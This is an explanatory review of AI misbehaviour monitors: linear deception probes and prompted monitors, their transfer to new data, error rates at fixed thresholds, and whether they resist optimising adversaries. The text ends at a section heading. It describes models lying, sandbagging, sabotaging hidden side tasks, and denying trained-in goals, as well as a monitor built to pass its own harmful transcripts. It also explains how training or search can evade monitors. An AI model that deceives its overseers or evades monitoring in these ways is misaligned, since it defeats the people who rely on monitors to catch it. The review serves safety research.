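# Does a misbehaviour monitor that generalises to new data also resist adversaries who optimise against it?

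## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A misbehaviour monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal computations, so that its developer can catch deception, sabotage or misuse. Developers rely on monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems behave as intended. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main oversight of the AI agents that developers run inside their own companies. Many of the techniques are new and their limits are unclear, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

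Suppose a developer trains a deception monitor on transcripts in which a language model plays a role and sometimes lies. She then tests it on three datasets not used in training, two about insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging), and it does well on all three. She now has to decide whether to rely on it against a user or AI system that benefits when the monitor fails to flag deception. The results are evidence that the monitor did not just learn the quirks of the role-play transcripts. But none of the test examples came from someone studying this monitor to find its mistakes.

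### Probes, prompted monitors and their error rates

Her monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. As the model processes text it computes, at each layer and for each token (a word or part of a word), a long list of numbers, and these are the activations. The simplest probe takes the lists from one layer, averages them over all the tokens to get a single list x̄, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

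score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The monitor flags the case if this score exceeds a chosen threshold. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples so that harmful ones tend to score high. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use this form as a baseline for Google's more elaborate probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe takes very little extra compute to run, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

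A prompted monitor is a language model instructed to read text and judge whether it shows misbehaviour. The developer attaches the transcript to a fixed instruction and parses the reply. Kramár and colleagues ask for a plain verdict, which leaves no threshold to adjust; other researchers ask for a graded suspicion score. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that developers now commonly watch agents this way, with the monitor reading the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Such a monitor can use as much compute as the model it watches, so it makes sense to put probes, which use little, in front of it. The internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has activation probes at the bottom, a model-based reviewer above them, and automated investigation and human responders above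 that.

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, reports measured rates for a probe that detects falsification. The table scales them to round numbers. Its harmful cases are whole agent runs and its harmless cases are single turns, because the benchmark measures misses per run and false positives per turn.

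| Threshold set so that the probe flags | Falsified runs flagged (of 1,000) | Falsified runs missed | Harmless turns flagged (of 10,000) | Harmless turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of harmless turns | 568 | 432 | 200 | 9,800 |
| 1% of harmless turns | 189 | 811 | 100 | 9,900 |

At the looser threshold, the monitor misses 432 of 1,000 falsified runs, or 43.2%. The stricter threshold produces 100 fewer false alarms but misses another 379 falsified runs, which raises the miss rate to 81.1%.

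The usual summary of a monitor's quality hides all of this. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe in the table has an AUROC of 0.979 in both rows, since AUROC does not depend on where the threshold sits. The high figure and the high miss rate are compatible. With an AUROC of 0.979, an average harmful case has about 2.1% of the harmless cases scoring above it, and a threshold that only the top 1% of harmless cases exceed may well lie above a great many harmful ones. (The imaginary developer is also luckier than most. When Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play and tested it on the same three kinds of data, its AUROC came to 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging.)

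A developer fixes a monitor's threshold before deployment, based on how heavily they weigh false alarms against misses. Kramár and colleagues, for example, weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. If every score then drifts upward on some new kind of text, the false-positive rate climbs, even though the ranking of cases and the AUROC can stay the same. A claim that a monitor "still works" on new data, or that it withstands attack, is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the miss rate at a stated false-positive rate.

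### Average error and worst error

A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that nobody chose in order to fool the monitor. For example, users may start pasting in whole codebases, making prompts far longer than those in the training set. Or the developer may fine-tune the underlying model, which changes its activations while the probe stays the same. Duan (2026) tested this problem across several kinds of update in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Transfer is a monitor's performance under natural shift, on datasets or models it was not trained on.

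Write miss(x) = 1 if the monitor fails to flag the harmful case x, and miss(x) = 0 if it flags it. If Q is the new distribution of harmful cases, a transfer test estimates

average miss rate = E[miss(x)], with x drawn from Q,

where E stands for the average. A modest sample of labelled cases from Q gives a fair estimate.

An optimising adversary is a person, a model or a training process that searches for harmful cases the monitor scores as harmless. Let A be the set of harmful cases within its reach. The quantity of interest is now

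worst case = the maximum of miss(x) over all x in A.

Since miss(x) is either 0 or 1, this maximum equals 1 as soon as A contains a single unflagged case, however rare that case may be under Q. Practically every monitor fails so strict a standard, which makes it useless for telling monitors apart. Researchers therefore tend to measure a hybrid. They draw ordinary harmful cases x from Q, let an attack search the set A(x) of variants that still do the harm, and count how often it finds one that the monitor passes:

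attack success rate = E[maximum of miss(x′) over x′ in A(x)], with x drawn from Q.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard measure for image classifiers, which has the same form, with A(x) as the set of slightly altered copies of a test image. The paper also points out that the search for the maximum is approximate in practice, so the published figure depends on the search used, and a better search can only make it worse. It counts 18 proposed defences that later researchers had shown to be less robust than first reported.

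The contents of A depend on what the adversary has to preserve. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of malware, whose author may rewrite the program in any way as long as it still runs and does the damage. Similarly, a user gains nothing by disguising a request to an AI so thoroughly that the answer no longer helps. A monitor succeeds if adversaries can get past it only by giving up the harm.

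A monitor can be tested on malicious data without facing an optimising adversary. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines one more distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A list of attack prompts compiled before the monitor existed is therefore another Q. It can still be a hard one. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Once the attack depends on the monitor's responses, though, the defender has no fixed distribution to sample, because retraining the monitor changes which attacks the search finds.

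Research on images makes this distinction a little differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if nobody has modified the images, so it includes a set of photographs chosen because one particular classifier got them wrong. For a monitor, how the data were selected matters more than whether they were edited. A set like that falls somewhere between ordinary new data and an adversary's optimisation, because its makers selected it against one classifier and then left it fixed.

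### Who or what does the searching

How well an adversary's search works depends on what the adversary can change and what it learns from each attempt. A taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the results. It further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the classifier's numerical score or only its final decision.

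A user seeking forbidden help can change only the words of the prompt, perhaps over many turns of conversation, and must use those words to affect the activations a probe reads. The user also gets little feedback, because the service either answers or doesn't, and a refusal may come from the model's own training and reveal nothing about the monitor. This feedback can still be enough, since NIST notes that recent black-box techniques evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. A provider that closes accounts after repeated flags makes it harder to send that many queries, but a test of the classifier alone will not measure this defence.

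A training process that rewards low monitor scores can change the model itself, and with it both the text and the activations. Developers create this adversary themselves, usually because they hope that penalising whatever the monitor flags will make the model more honest. But the penalty shrinks just as much if the model still deceives and only the detectable signs disappear, so training can produce evasion that nobody intended. The process also gets extremely detailed feedback. In the experiments of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), a probe with frozen parameters entered training both as a penalty on each response and as a term acting on the activations, from which the training algorithm can calculate which small changes to the model lower the score. Gilmer and colleagues class adversarial robustness under Goodhart's law, the observation that a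 metric stops being useful once it becomes a target, which fits training against a monitor especially well.

Researchers dispute how much pressure ordinary training puts on a probe. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), an AI safety research organisation, argue that typical reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) puts more pressure on a model's outputs than on its internal representations, and that suppressing those representations tends to damage the model's abilities. If so, probes should withstand training better than monitors that read text. The team also argue that a detector that fails under optimisation can still help to evaluate a finished model but is not good enough to steer training. This distinction may be less clean than it sounds, since a developer who repeatedly revises a model until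 the detector stops flagging it is also optimising against the detector, though slowly and by hand.

A deployed agent trying to avoid detection ordinarily cannot change its own weights. It can choose its actions and when to take them, and it has some control over what it writes in its reasoning. It may get no feedback before the attempt that matters, because one flagged attempt could end its deployment. But it may already know something about the monitor, because published descriptions of monitors can end up in its training data and the monitor may be a closely related model. Developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). To demonstrate the danger, FAR.AI's team built a model that judges nearly all transcripts accurately as a monitor but always passes its own transcripts when they contain help with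 biological weapons. That monitor would get an excellent score on held-out datasets unless they included its own transcripts on that subject.

A result about one of these adversaries is weak evidence about the others. A monitor may resist a user who sees only its yes-or-no verdict but fail in a training run that has access to its exact score.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The strongest way transfer could predict resistance is by guaranteeing it, so that every monitor that works on new data also withstands adversaries. One monitor that does well on new data but badly under attack is enough to refute this.

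A more modest claim is that, among many monitors, those that transfer better also tend to resist adversaries better, even if none resists well. If that is true, a developer could choose between two monitors by their transfer results, which are much easier to obtain than results from a serious attack. Checking the claim requires testing many classifiers for both transfer and resistance, on the scale of the 204 image models that Taori and colleagues tested in 213 conditions. The analysis also has to account for general capability, because a monitor built on a more capable model may score higher on every test. Taori and colleagues found a similar effect in image models, where much of the apparent robustness to shifted data came from higher accuracy on the original test.

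The useful claim for someone building monitors is that a change which improves transfer, such as more varied training data, also improves resistance. This intervention claim could be false even if the ranking claim is true. If probes on larger models both transfer and resist better, the two qualities will go together across monitors, yet training a small model's probe on more datasets might improve only its transfer. An intervention might also improve resistance without guaranteeing it, for example by cutting an attacker's success rate from 90% to 70%. Kramár and colleagues report that their new probe designs cope with very long prompts, but that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. This is evidence against the intervention claim for those techniques, but it leaves the ranking claim open.

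A monitor that generalises to new data might also resist adversaries, because one that responds to deception itself, rather than to incidental features of role-played dialogue, should do better both on new datasets and against an adversary who removes those features. But it might still fail against an adversary, because new datasets mostly add cases of the kind that ordinary use produces, while an adversary can search for inputs that ordinary use never produces and on which no transfer test has checked the monitor's scores.

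## How well monitors transfer to new data and new models

The three test sets in the developer's example come from a real study. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to test whether they would detect it deceiving people in situations unlike the training data. One training set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. In the tests, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this performance promising for future monitoring systems but insufficient as a robust defence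 against deception.

Those detection rates now look too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce them only by following the released code, which appears to set the threshold differently from the published method. The probe's score for a response is an average over its tokens, so a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless responses and set a threshold that 1% of those tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. The correction does not change the AUROCs.

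### The same test on smaller models

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models read responses written by Llama-3.3-70B instead of generating their own. For each model, the researcher trained one probe on role-play, one on insider trading and one on sandbagging. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. Over the 30 tests on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

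The role-play probes did especially badly on sandbagging. Their AUROCs were between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually scored deceptive answers below honest ones. Reversing the scores would have raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to do this.

The datasets' formats may explain much of this. The role-play responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging dataset, a probe could separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly even on the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the probe had found some quirk of the text. Technical choices also matter. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same five models, Yoo and Skapars got an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while the replication got 0.157. Yoo and Skapars read activations from about halfway through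 the model, and the replication read them from a little over a quarter of the way through.

Transfer could be poor because a small model has no common representation of deception across these datasets, or because training on role-play fails to find one that exists. Yoo and Skapars tested this using principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They trained probes on the target datasets using only the top 100 components of the role-play activations. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the information was available in those components.

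Yoo and Skapars then searched for a smaller set of components that would let a role-play probe transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples, but they trained the probe's weights only on role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components, and the resulting probes nearly matched those trained on the target data. Role-play data is therefore enough to train a probe that transfers, provided the probe uses only the right components. An ordinary role-play probe puts its largest weights on other components, and keeping only those did not improve transfer.

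The search needs labelled examples of the deception the developer hopes to catch, so it cannot help with unfamiliar kinds. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play examples at either end of each component and rate how well the contrast would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. These gains were 78% and 25% of those from the search that used labels. The experiments cover one model and one source dataset, and the largest gain came where the shift was milder.

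### New styles and new kinds of lie

Some shifts change the style of the text but not the kind of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, under eight changes of style. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the original data, but their performance fell sharply on the restyled data. A third-party summary of the paper lists pirate talk, slang and sarcasm among the styles, and gives average AUROCs of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. Adding some of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the remaining styles to between 0.979 and 0.983.

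Kumar concludes that narrow training data causes the fragility. This is convincing for style, because the probes were tested on styles they had not seen. But the type of deception was the same throughout. A system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, so a probe that had learned to detect the instruction to lie would also have passed.

Varied training data helped much less when the type of lie changed. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. In some, a model stated a fact correctly when asked neutrally but contradicted it under pressure. In others, it denied an ability it had, gave a false account of its reasoning, or abandoned its answer to agree with the user. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether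 they had lied. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, so this kind of detector has far more capacity to learn than a linear probe.

Training a detector on half the types of lie raised its AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but its AUROC on the other half levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely above what the same model achieved with prompting alone. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Detectors transferred to lies that resembled their training data on the surface. One trained on a model's false denials that it could handle ASCII art also caught deliberate underperformance at chess, where the model again claims to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. *False Sense of Security* (2026) reports that probes for malicious prompts similarly rely on surface patterns.

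Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure to transfer. When a model is trained to say whether it lied, it may have no access to what caused its answer. Some of the "lies" may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever a user suggests, with no false belief or plan behind them. And a role-playing model may temporarily hold the beliefs of its character. The last two would make some of the labels wrong, and about a quarter of the labels did change when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. Part of the failure may therefore arise because the examples labelled as lies don't all show the same behaviour. Developers will have the same trouble labelling their own data.

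One response is to build probes for particular types of deception instead of a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70% of a probe's performance to the instruction given to the model when generating the training data, and reports that targeting particular types of deception improved performance by an average of 20% across ten scenarios. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, also advise organisations to build specialised probes for the threats they expect. But when Cooney and colleagues tried those training sets on their own broad collection of lies, the median balanced accuracy across models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing scores 0.5.) One model's probe improved from 0.84 to 0.92,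 while another's fell from 0.95 to 0.82. Specialised probes also require the developer to guess the type of deception in advance, which is hard if an adversary can choose it.

### The geometry of transfer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) explains the mixed results by arguing that a model has many directions separating truth from falsehood. Some work across most subjects, some work in only one, and others lie in between. A probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of these directions, and how far it transfers depends on the mixture.

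Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, the model Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had studied. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type generalised well to the other four and to some of the earlier tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-play.

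The probe failed on two new datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first contains sycophantic lies, in which the model answers a science question one way when asked plainly and another way after a self-described expert states a different belief. In the second, the model is told to play a dishonest person, so the user expects falsehoods and a true statement counts as the lie. This second failure reflects the dataset's definition of a lie more than a flaw in the probe, since a probe for literal truth should get such cases wrong. The failure on sycophantic lies is more serious, because a chatbot might tell them in ordinary use.

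To explain which probes transfer where, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on one dataset, with weights w_A, to a probe trained on the test dataset, with weights w_B. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

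Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's activations, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the variance were the same in every direction, the formula would reduce to the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100. Two probes' weights can differ completely along the remaining directions with little effect on their test scores, because the activations hardly vary there. Weighting by the covariance discounts these differences and emphasises those along directions where the test cases differ.

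The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test cases, taken before the final squashing step. The numerator of the formula is the covariance of the two sets of scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted AUROC across pairs of datasets with an R² of 0.98, meaning that a linear fit explains 98% of the variation. The R² for ordinary cosine similarity was 0.56. In simulated data, the R² never fell below 0.95 for the Mahalanobis measure but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary one. Low cosine similarity between two probes is therefore poor evidence that the model represents two kinds of lie separately, although researchers have often interpreted it that way.

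This close fit is less surprising given that the measure is in effect a correlation between two probes' scores. A probe trained on the test domain ranks its cases almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores closely track it will rank them well too. But a developer needs labelled lies from the new domain to train the test-domain probe, and with those she could simply measure the original probe's AUROC. The similarity can therefore explain a transfer result, but it cannot predict how a monitor will do on a kind of deception that nobody has collected examples of. It also gives almost no weight to directions in which ordinary test data barely varies, even if an adversary could push the activations along them.

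Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, including sycophantic lying. So a general direction does exist, even though training on one domain misses it. The joint probe's success shows that one probe can cover many known kinds of lie, but it was trained on examples of each kind, so we can't tell how well it would detect a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

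Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect what a model does. They steered a smaller Llama model by adding a truth direction to its internal computation while it considered 1,024 factual questions, then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. On average, the domain-specific directions increased this gap by 0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. A general direction may therefore accompany truthful answers without helping to produce them. A monitor could still use it, but training against the monitor might remove the signal and leave the lying intact. The evidence for this interpretation is weak because both effects are small, and Ying and colleagues think the difference probably arises because the questions are purely factual and the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy.

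### Larger and more varied training sets

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt at a general probe. It introduces FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of material. Half the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the same transcript. Defining dishonesty this way lets the labels be reused for any competent model, without finding out what that model believes. Most transcripts are existing conversations with a question added at the end, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, followed by an honest or dishonest reply.

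They compared four probe designs. The simplest trains a linear probe at each of several layers and averages the results. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. Both read a single token near the end. The third combines the layers and measures how features vary together over many tokens. The fourth is a small transformer, the architecture language models use, which can relate any token and layer to the others.

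The main tests were SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which AI agents use software tools to carry out long tasks. In some runs the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each action, the monitor appended a question asking whether the agent had done anything unrequested, then compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best prompted monitors that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. The difference could be much larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising with more training data at about 153,000 examples, the full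 training set.

This seems to contradict the finding by Hopkins and colleagues that adding datasets does not help. One difference is scale, since they trained on about 5,000 examples at a time. They also tested on types of lie that were absent from the training data, whereas the sabotage tests mainly changed the setting, from short conversations to long agentic runs. An agent that denies its side task is still contradicting what the transcript shows it doing, as in the training data. A probe may well detect a familiar kind of falsehood in a new setting but miss an unfamiliar kind in an ordinary chat.

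Hollinsworth and colleagues did test probes on lies that the transcript does not expose. In one test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions either truthfully or in line with the official position. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. In another test, a hint induced models to change an answer they had given consistently, and the probes had to detect whether the new answer matched the old belief. The two designs that read many tokens did best, but on larger models the better one did only about as well as simply measuring how inclined the model was to admit the change.

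The sabotage results depend on some choices that developers would have to make before deploying a monitor. The question appended on BashArena explicitly mentioned a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. Each detector's threshold came from the harmless steps in the test itself, which guarantees the stated false-positive rate on that test. In the main experiments, the agents had orders to commit sabotage, but neither they nor anyone else optimised against the probes by searching for sabotage the probes would miss.

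### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, somebody told or pressured the model to lie. Training could also produce a model that lies without any such instruction in the transcript. To study this, Cooney and colleagues built 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a flaw for researchers to examine. They began with a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as assuming that the user is a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They collected transcripts of the model following the prompt, edited them lightly, removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited transcripts.

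Cooney and colleagues kept only transcripts in which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed what it then denied. Many earlier model organisms lacked a comparable check, so a detector that seemed to fail on them may have been right that there was no lie. Cooney and colleagues also checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. For example, a model that believed the user was female would choose feminine endings for the user when asked to translate a sentence into French.

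They tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. One follows the design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, which they introduced, uses the model's activations while it answers whether it lied in its last message. The third uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table shows median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
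|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A prompted monitor that could read the reasoning scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy on the models trained to lie. This figure overstates the monitor's accuracy, because Cooney and colleagues had selected transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

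Fine-tuning seems to explain only some of the drops in the table. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, the first probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its failure on the fine-tuned models seems to come from fine-tuning, even though those models were not trained to evade a probe. Cooney and colleagues applied no adversarial pressure to the detectors, and they call training model organisms directly against detectors an important next step.

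Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of the same organisms and an eighth of their own. Their probes had to distinguish a model's denial of its real hidden goal from its denial of a goal it did not have. The AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. The larger training set and richer probe designs probably explain some of the improvement, but the evaluations also used different methods to choose and score the denials. Scoring the model's inclination to admit the truth worked just as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for their most elaborate probe.

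The researchers argue that when the mathematics organism denies underperforming, it may not really believe that it underperforms. When they first put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. The explanation is plausible and fits this result. But if researchers can always explain a miss by doubting the model's belief, it is hard to say what would count as a failure of the probe.

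Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism raises the same problem in a form closer to deployment. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate. When free-tier users asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, a developer who questioned the model only as a free user would get a clean result from a working probe, while the model went on misleading business customers.

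### From one model to another

Each of these probes works on a single model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes for every model they tested, and Cooney and colleagues did the same, including for each model organism. This was largely unavoidable, because a probe's weights apply to the particular activations it was trained on, and another model may have a different number of them. A claim that probes "transfer across models" therefore means that the same training data and probe design produce a good monitor when a new probe is trained on another model. Duan's tests of model updates were different because they left a finished probe in place while the model under it changed.

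The recipe tends to work better on more capable models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a model's general capability and the four detectors' balanced accuracy on prompted lies. (A rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.) In the FIBS experiments, every probe also did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Model size may therefore explain some of the gap between the near-perfect AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B and the near-random ones on models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. However, Kumar found that probes trained on a single style failed worst on the larger Gemma models.

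Chat training can also make a probe less effective, even when developers are not trying to evade it. Ying and colleagues compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions made from them. Probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Chat training had apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

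*AgentDecept* avoids needing a new probe for each model by replaying every agent's transcript through a single open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that model's activations. One probe can then monitor agents whose own activations are inaccessible, such as Google's Gemini models. But GLM-4.7-Flash processes only the record of what the agent wrote and did. The method therefore loses the main advantage of a probe, which is access to information in the agent's activations that doesn't appear in its transcript.

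### When the ranking transfers and the threshold does not

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has a high AUROC but catches only 18.9% of falsified runs at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 5% false-positive rate, it catches all of them. The test contains just 37 falsified runs, so 18.9% means 7 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. A second detector in the benchmark, which also covers concealment and evasive wording, has an AUROC of 0.943. It catches 17.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate and still misses about a quarter at 5%.

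On the trained liars, the probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary instruction-following data, as a developer would before deployment, and it did not suit conversations about hidden goals. A better threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but choosing one requires labelled cases from the new setting. Studies that report only AUROC, or that set the threshold on the test data as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for sabotage, do not test whether a threshold transfers.

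## What geometry and probability say about average and worst-case error

If new cases are old ones with random noise added, an exact formula relates a linear probe's average error, which a transfer test estimates, to the single error that an adversary needs. Real datasets differ in other ways, and the relationship is much weaker for them.

### The nearest error to a linear probe

Suppose a linear probe correctly flags a harmful case. In activation space, the points that score exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary. The shortest path from the harmful case to this boundary is perpendicular to it and has length d.

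Now add Gaussian noise by changing each of the case's n activations by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can affect the verdict. This part is a single Gaussian number whose standard deviation is also σ, however many activations there are, and the probe misses the case when that number exceeds d. The miss rate under noise, μ, is therefore

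μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For a miss rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 2.33σ away. The noise vector is usually much longer, because its n components give it a typical length of σ√n.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with small images, each made of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of images with added noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, while the noise typically has a length of 5.54. An adversary can therefore cause an error every time with a change less than one-twentieth the size of the random noise that causes one 1% of the time. For a linear probe on 8,192 activations, the size used in the Llama-3.3-70B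 studies, the same 1% error rate puts the nearest error at 2.33σ, while typical noise has a length of 90.5σ, about 39 times as far.

The ratio of 39 measures how inefficient random noise is as an attack, and a low miss rate under noise therefore reveals little about the miss rate under a deliberate attack. If the images had only three numbers each, the nearest error would still be at 0.23, but typical noise would have a length of just 0.17. Extra dimensions lengthen the noise without bringing the error any closer. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, make a related objection to the idea that high dimension by itself makes classifiers fragile. They enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and retrained a linear classifier. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes, and the changes that fooled it were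 just as visible in the larger images.

An adversary may not be able to move the activations in every direction. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analyse the case where it can use only m directions, chosen at random. On average, those directions contain a share m/n of the squared length of the probe's weights, so the shortest path to the boundary becomes about √(n/m) times as long. Activations in the Llama study varied appreciably along fewer than 100 directions. With m = 100 and n = 8,192, the distance to the nearest error grows from 2.33σ to about 21σ, and typical noise goes from 39 times that distance to about 4 times.

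However, the directions in which real data vary are not random, and a probe trained on the data may well put most of its weight on them. If it put all its weight there, the adversary would again need a push of only 2.33σ. Noise confined to the same 100 directions would have a typical length of 10σ, again about 4 times the length of the push.

### Curved boundaries

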